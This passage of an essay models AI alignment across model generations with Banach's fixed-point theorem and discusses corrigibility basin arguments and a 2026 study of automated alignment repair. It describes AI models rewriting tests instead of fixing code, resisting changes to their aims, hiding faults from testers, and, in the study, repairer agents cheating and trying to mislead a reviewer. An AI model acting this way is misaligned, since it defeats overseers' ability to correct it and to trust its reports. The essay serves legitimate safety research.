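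The proof also applies to hypotheses other than languages. Suppose A is the disposition to repair a faulty program and B the disposition to rewrite the tests. Even if a laboratory started with a model that always repairs the program, in the long run 30% of its models would rewrite the tests. In an AI model, the counterpart of the prior would be everything in training, apart from the predecessor's examples, that makes one disposition easier to learn than another. Griffiths and Kalish interpret the prior just as broadly for people. It can reflect a learner's other experience, memory limits or general method of learning, as well as anything innate.

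The end point also depends on how learners choose. If each one adopts whichever language is more probable, a signal for B makes the learner choose B, because the probability of A is then 0.368, below one half. Learners therefore follow the signal, which is wrong 20% of the time in both directions, and the chain ends at 0.5. If the signal were right only 65% of the time, the probability of A would be about 0.56 even after a signal for B, so every learner would choose A, whatever the first teacher spoke. The same prior can therefore lead to 0.5, 0.7 or 1.

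Real training resembles this model only loosely, because language models don't calculate posteriors explicitly and their training changes between generations. But the model does show that the assumptions shared by all generations can determine the outcome even if nobody chose them as a target.

### Correcting the specification

So far the specification has stayed fixed while the models changed. Some writers on AI safety expect capable models to also notice and repair mistakes in the specification. If they do, a slightly wrong specification might be good enough.

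Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave an influential argument of this kind about corrigible AI, which accepts correction from its overseers and helps with it. Jeremy Gillen quotes the argument at length in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. Christiano argues that a corrigible AI may have only a rough idea of what its overseer wants, but it knows the overseer would want that idea to improve, so it would build successors that share the overseer's preferences more closely than it does.

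*Requirements for a basin of attraction to alignment* extends the idea to any capable AI that is close enough to full alignment. Such an AI would conclude, on its own or from published work, that it should keep learning about human values, and would act on that conclusion. To do so, it must be willing to change its own rule for ranking outcomes. *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* argues that it should be, because people build an AI for a purpose, which makes misalignment a design flaw that ought to be fixed. The argument's weak point is that an AI could understand that its goal is not the one its makers intended and pursue it anyway.

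In the comments under the essay *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, one commenter asks about a first model that is not perfectly aligned but wants to be, and regards its misalignment as a set of bad habits to break. Another replies that the model would correct its mistakes by its own criteria. If its makers meant to aim it at human flourishing but accidentally aimed it at something slightly different ("human schmourishing"), this commenter argues, it would get better at pursuing the wrong thing and would resist attempts to change its aim. The first commenter agrees that the target needs a definition, but thinks a short one would do, like the mission statement of a research project on what people value.

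The weighted model shows what the disagreement turns on. Let h be 0, let the first model be at 0, and let the first specification be wrong, at 0.5. Each successor is at 0.8v + 0.2s as before, but the specification now changes too. Suppose first that people compare it with what they actually want and remove 10% of its error in each generation:

v′ = 0.8v + 0.2s and s′ = 0.9s

The models get worse at first, reaching about 0.27 after six generations, and then improve. They are at 0.11 after 20 generations and approach 0.

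Now suppose instead that each model revises the specification to bring it 10% closer to its own values:

v′ = 0.8v + 0.2s and s′ = 0.9s + 0.1v

The models and the specification again approach each other, but v + 2s never changes, so both end at a third of its starting value. Here that is 1/3, because the first model is at 0 and the first specification is at 0.5. This process is not a contraction, because every model that agrees with its specification is a fixed point. Care taken with the first model has a permanent effect, but agreement between model and specification is not evidence that either is right.

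Self-correction therefore leads to h only if something in each generation carries information about h. Christiano's corrigible AI gets that information from its overseer, so it can correct errors in its beliefs about what the overseer wants. But if the error is in its willingness to defer, or in its idea of who the overseer is, the overseer's information may never have any effect.

Gillen doubts that even willing models and attentive people would find the errors that matter. He compares the task to building a cargo ship that you can test only on a lake. You can fix leaks and drag until the ship passes every test, but most of the difficulty is in predicting what a storm will do to it after ten years of wear. For an AI, the storm corresponds to the period after it has helped run large research projects, redesigned itself and thought hard about its own aims. A model might have a desire that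 it never acts on because it has no chance of fulfilling it yet, or good habits that it would drop after examining them closely. Testing beforehand would reveal neither, and the model itself might not know.

Trying to fix the errors people notice can also make matters worse. The easiest fix is to add training examples that penalise the bad behaviour, but Gillen points out that this may only teach the model to pass the test, which destroys the evidence of the problem. He accepts that each problem found and fixed improves the odds a little, but he expects the gains to run out quickly and thinks this way of building highly capable AI is nearly certain to fail. He bases this estimate on imagining, in detail, flaws that could pass every test, and he acknowledges that searching for such flaws could lead him to exaggerate the risk.

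People also disagree about how close the fixed point needs to be to h. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that small flaws are dangerous in an AI that pursues long-term goals of its own as hard as it can, but that the aim should be AI that follows instructions safely, which leaves more room for error. If every point within 0.5 of h were safe, the process with k = 0.8 and a one-generation error of 0.1 would be just good enough. If only points within 0.05 were safe, then with the same k the bound would guarantee a safe end only for a one-generation error of 0.01 or less.

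## Contraction only near the target

A training process that corrects small faults may not correct large ones. A model with minor flaws might help its makers remove them, while a model that opposed its makers might sabotage its successor's training. Then T would shrink distances near the target h but not everywhere. A local version of Banach's theorem covers this case.

### The theorem on a region

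Let B be the set of all points whose distance from h is at most r. Suppose that

- for any two points x and y in B, d(T(x), T(y)) ≤ k · d(x, y), with k below 1, and
- d(h, T(h)) ≤ (1 − k) · r.

Then T maps B into itself and has exactly one fixed point there, and every lineage that starts in B converges to that point. With k = 0.8 and r = 1, one round of training may move a perfectly aligned model by at most 0.2. With k = 0.99, the limit is 0.01.

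The proof takes one line beyond Banach's theorem. For any x in B, the triangle inequality gives

d(h, T(x)) ≤ d(h, T(h)) + d(T(h), T(x)) ≤ (1 − k) · r + k · r = r

so T(x) is also in B. The set B contains all its limits, so it is complete if the whole space is. T is therefore a contraction from a complete space to itself, and Banach's theorem does the rest. The region need not be a ball. Mathematics-Online's *Banach Fixed-Point Theorem* states the result for any non-empty closed set in ordinary space that T maps into itself.

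The fixed point can lie on the edge of B. If h = 0 and T(v) = 0.8v + 0.2, a perfectly aligned model moves by exactly 0.2 and its lineage approaches 1. (This is why lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, which leave the edge out of the region, require the first move to be strictly smaller than the limit.) So the theorem guarantees that a lineage stays within r of the target, but not that it approaches the target. By the earlier bound, a move of 0.05 would put the fixed point within 0.25 of h.

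Nothing follows for models outside B. Take h = 0 and

T(v) = 0.5v + 0.5v³

Within 0.4 of the target, T is a contraction with k = 0.74. A lineage that starts at 0.9 is outside this region but still converges to 0, passing through 0.81, 0.68, 0.49 and 0.31. A lineage that starts at 1.1 moves away from 0, to 1.22, 1.51, 2.46 and 8.67, and one that starts at exactly 1 stays there. The basin of attraction of 0 is everything strictly between −1 and 1. The theorem guarantees convergence in only part of this basin and does not identify its boundary.

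Even if each successor lands up to e away from where T would put it, the lineage stays in B as long as d(h, T(h)) + e is at most (1 − k) · r. With k = 0.8, r = 1 and a first move of 0.1, the lineage stays in B if no error is larger than 0.1. A single large error can still take it out. If each generation had a 2% chance of such an error, about half of all lineages would have left B after 34 generations.

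### Successors that share the overseer's preferences

Paul Christiano's 2017 post *Corrigibility* compares two kinds of AI agent that build successors. An ordinary agent prefers successors that share its own preferences. If those are a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, the distortion persists, as in perfect copying, or grows when later agents also make mistakes. A corrigible agent wants its successors to share the overseer's preferences, so the distortion can shrink. Christiano compares the ordinary case to walking along a balance beam and the corrigible case to walking along the bottom of a ravine. He adds that small errors matter less in the corrigible case, and that people can think of failures there as separate events, as in the 2% example.

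The width of the ravine depends on why the AI accepts correction. If the AI shares the overseer's long-term goals and accepts correction only because it serves them, Christiano argues, a slight difference in goals could make the two adversaries, so r would be close to zero. He prefers what he calls act-based agents, which follow the overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference that the agent be correctable. Such an agent turns off when someone presses the off button because that is what the person wants. Christiano thinks even a crude picture of people is enough to predict that they want the button to work and don't want to be lied to. He expects this to get easier as models become more capable, which would make r large and keep it large.

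He accepts that some "small" changes to a mind would still make it fall out of the ravine, and says that designers must build AI so that likely successors avoid them. Some critics think such changes would be hard to avoid because a mind can change in so many ways. If a model could go wrong in a million independent ways, each with a one-in-a-million chance of not being corrected, the chance that all of them were corrected would be about 37%. But the ways of going wrong are probably not independent, and training may move models in only a few directions.

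The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky also objected that an AI might seem corrigible while weak, then develop extreme behaviour when it reconsidered the same principle with greater intelligence. In terms of the theorem, r and k could change as models become more capable. Christiano replies that the principle would shape how the AI reasons rather than being something it explicitly considers. He grants that corrigibility learned through training could still fail in unfamiliar situations.

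### Models that choose to learn human values

*Requirements for a basin of attraction to alignment* makes a similar claim about any capable AI that is nearly aligned. It lists three requirements:

- **Willingness to change.** The AI must be willing to revise its goals, and must stay willing while they still differ from human values. It can't use its current goals to judge a proposed revision, because they would always reject it.
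- **The right direction.** The revisions must aim at human values. The AI has to understand that people want it to be aligned, which the post considers fairly obvious, and it has to care.
- **Net progress.** Repeated revisions must bring the AI closer to alignment on the whole, without leaving the basin on the way. The post calls this a large and challenging research project, so the AI and the people helping it must be capable enough to succeed.

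Willingness to change rules out perfect copying, where k is 1. The right direction puts the fixed point near h. Net progress combines a k below 1 with the condition that T keeps the region inside itself. The two basin arguments then compare as follows:

| | *Corrigibility* | *Requirements for a basin of attraction to alignment* |
|---|---|---|
| Target h | A model that shares its overseer's preferences exactly | A model whose decisions people would agree with if they were well informed and thinking clearly |
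| Map T | A model helps to build its successor under an overseer | A model, with people's help, studies human values and revises its goals |
| Constant k | The share of the error about the overseer's preferences that survives a generation | The share of the mismatch with human values that survives a revision |
| Radius r | The largest error at which a model still accepts correction | The largest mismatch at which a model still cares what people want and can find it out |

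Neither post gives a number for k or r, or specifies a distance measure. Both also deal with the distance from a model to the target, whereas a contraction shrinks the distance between any two models. Distance to the target is enough for convergence if h is a fixed point and there is a single k below 1 such that every model within r of h has a successor at most k times as far from h. The distance after n generations is then at most kⁿ times the original distance. Christiano argues only that an overseer would want the AI's approximation to get "better rather than worse". A lineage whose distance from the target goes from 1 to 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on gets better in every generation, but it never gets closer than 0.5.

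*Alignment has a Basin of Attraction*, an earlier post in the same series, argues that r is moderately large. An AI is inside the basin if it understands four things: that fallible people made its goals, that people want those goals to match their own, that a mismatch is therefore a design flaw, and that people's wishes come first when those conflict with its own goals. The post compares missing all this to building an aeroplane without wings. As evidence, it reports that GPT-4 gave a reassuring answer when asked whether people would want an AI with the wrong goals to correct those goals.

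That answer shows that GPT-4 knew what people want, which is the easy half of the requirement about direction. The AI must also put their wishes first, which is a motivation rather than a fact it could work out, so the argument assumes much of what designers would have to achieve.

The post also counts some terrible outcomes as convergence. For example, AI systems could wipe out humanity, later realise that this was a mistake, and recreate people. A lineage that satisfies the local theorem stays in B, so it would avoid such outcomes if every model in B were safe. A large basin is therefore less reassuring than a large region in which every model is safe.

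Direct evidence on corrigibility is scarce. The AI safety researcher Max Harms has proposed training AI with corrigibility as its only goal. According to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him, Harms says that essentially no empirical work has followed, and that no benchmarks, training runs or papers test the idea.

### Whether overseers need a basin too

In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Wei Dai pointed out a gap in Christiano's argument. If people can be wrong about their own values, then the overseer, like the AI, has a distorted version of the right values. An overseer may give too much weight to a contemporary ideology, have no interest in arguments against their moral beliefs, or be careless about new situations, such as exotic experiences that AI makes possible or messages that an AI has optimised to persuade them. Calling a corrigible AI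 safe therefore seems to assume that the overseer and the AI together would converge on the overseer's true values, despite starting with distorted ones.

Dai argues that if human values have such a basin, Christiano has less reason to prefer corrigibility, because an AI that tried to learn human values directly could also start with a rough version and improve it.

One reply is that Dai has overlooked where each generation gets its information. When an ordinary AI improves itself, each version inherits its values from the last, so it inherits any mistakes too. Each corrigible successor can instead check again what the same living people want, and it would be odd if they all made the same mistake. Another part of the reply is that a person's deeper preferences are a fact about that person, which a sufficiently capable AI could discover even if the person had misdescribed them.

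In the weighted model, a living overseer supplies s anew in each generation, which keeps k below 1 and makes the lineage converge to s. But Dai's question is whether s is close to h, and a small k doesn't bring s any closer to h. The reply answers him only if the AI can work out what people really want, beyond what they say, and if there is a definite answer to find.

The reply also depends on the people staying roughly the same, and it includes the concession that the AI systems might lock in bad values by nudging people's preferences. If the models influenced their overseer, the overseer and the models would come to agree, but not necessarily near h, as with the earlier specification, which each model shifted towards its own values.

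In the comments on Dai's post, one reader guesses that there is a broad basin if people are careful enough. A system could use its current best idea of what counts as a mistake to check its reasoning, and might remove errors faster than it added them. The reader thinks the basin is very thin in some dimensions and very thick in others, which would make r a poor summary of its shape. If a basin extended 10 units either side of the target in one direction and 0.1 in another, no ball with a radius above 0.1 would fit inside it, so careful work on the thick direction would gain little.

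Dai doubts that people will be careful enough. He gave what he called a generous estimate that the equivalent of three people worked full-time on how AI risk relates to doing philosophy well or to the preferences that shape people's other preferences. Another reader asks whether the process would have only one end point, since people's opinions would change in a society that AI had helped to build. People might take a series of steps that each seemed reasonable at the time and reach a state that people today would reject, such as a life of constant artificial pleasure. The local theorem rules out more than one end point within B, but only if the combined influence of people on AI and AI on people is a contraction there.

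### Faults that training does not shrink

Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* accepts that testing and repair will remove the faults people can detect. His objection concerns the rest, and a model with two kinds of error makes it precise. Let a be the error that tests reveal and b the error that appears only in conditions the tests can't reproduce. Let the total distance from the target be a + b, and suppose that each generation has

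a′ = 0.5a and b′ = b

If a and b both start at 0.5, the total goes from 1 to 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, the same sequence that stalled at 0.5 above. Two models that differ only in b stay the same distance apart, so k is 1 however quickly a shrinks. The trait that tests missed in the earlier example doubled in each generation, but Gillen's argument requires only that a hidden error persists.

Repairs that only teach a model to pass the test turn visible error into hidden error. Suppose each generation's repairs convert half of the visible error a into hidden error b, so that a′ = 0.5a and b′ = b + 0.5a. If a and b both start at 0.5, then after seven generations a has fallen to about 0.004, but the total error is still 1.

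Gillen thinks that a corrigible model would find some of its hidden faults by introspection and could report them, but that it would be guessing about most of the important changes ahead, just like the researchers. A commenter suggests a middle ground, in which the model notices a problem as conditions change and reports it while it still wants help. Gillen agrees that this can happen, but thinks many changes would be too quick, since someone who realises that a habit works against their goals usually stops endorsing it at once. The commenter answers that people often take years to change a habit, and that loss of religious faith tends to come in stages. Gillen partly accepts the comparison, but says that a capable AI would have more ways to change itself and more reason to do so.

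He gives similar answers to two proposals for better testing. Developers could test and retrain an AI continuously as its role expands, but an AI capable enough to do research might hide a new unwillingness to accept correction. They could also read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the model can't write down a conflict it hasn't discovered yet, and later models may do more of their thinking without writing it out.

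Gillen grants that better tests and better tools for looking inside models would still improve the odds, but he expects those gains to level off. A developer must then decide whether to continue or to stop until people know how to build corrigibility that survives the change in conditions. That decision depends on how much risk remains once the gains level off. In the example, the first repairs look impressive, but the decision depends on b = 0.5, which the tests don't measure.

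Another commenter expects the process to speed up, because more capable AI would do more of the alignment work itself. Gillen replies that the shortage is of people's ability to correct the course, not of labour, since extrapolating from safe tests to unsafe settings takes more theoretical understanding than they have. In the one good outcome he sees for the gradual approach, engineers or their AI systems realise this in time and push for a pause to develop designs that people can understand.

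### Automated repair of known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested how well AI can repair faults that people already know how to measure. It covered ten faults, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception, power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to train it out of a small open model with 2 to 7 billion weights. The agents read the research literature, proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes at a time and compared scores. They could not see the test questions, train on benchmark data or use a stronger model's answers.

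For each fault, a method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. In terms of the basin arguments, one round of repair multiplied the measured distance from the target by between 0.04 and 0.74. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, since each comes from the best of many noisy attempts. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier system from the same research programme that had already reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak, a trick for getting a model to ignore its restrictions.

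Some results suggest that such repairs do more than teach a model to pass the test. All ten winning methods also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents never optimised for. Methods still worked when the researchers applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In nearly all cases they also did better in open-ended conversations where another AI invented new scenarios to provoke the fault. But the agents optimised for three to five benchmarks at once, and when Chen and colleagues gave them only one, the improvement did not generalise. How much of a fault a repair removes therefore depends on how many different ways people can measure it.

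The study's safeguards also appear to have missed some damage. The agents could not submit a method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but the check would usually miss a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but a drop in all ten cases suggests that the repairs did weaken this ability.

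One experiment came closer to successor training. Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet could only create training data, and it worked on all ten faults together because fixing one can worsen another. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 examples, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. The comparison favours Sonnet's version because Sonnet optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the score. For the small models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and judged these audits, so a fault that Claude models share could escape notice.

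A monitor found that the repairers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these cases were reruns of the same method to get a lucky score, but in eight the repairers tried to mislead the reviewer, for example by disguising a banned plan. None of the methods Chen and colleagues report came from cheating. They warn that a model more intent on high scores might manipulate the evaluation itself.

These results don't settle the dispute, because Gillen's argument predicts that AI will do well on faults that people can measure. The study did not test faults that are too new or rare to have a benchmark. It also did not check whether the repairs last through long training on other tasks, which is the kind of change in conditions Gillen has in mind. Chen and colleagues also expect harder faults to appear only during work that takes days, where each test is slow, so alignment might improve more slowly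 than capability.

The study covered one round of repair, and no repaired model trained a successor, so it gives no estimate of how much of a fault survives from one generation to the next. A more direct test of Gillen's claim would be to plant a fault in a model, let automated researchers repair the model without a benchmark for that fault, and measure how much of it was left after several generations. If the planted fault shrank along with the measured ones, b would not be as independent of a as his argument requires.
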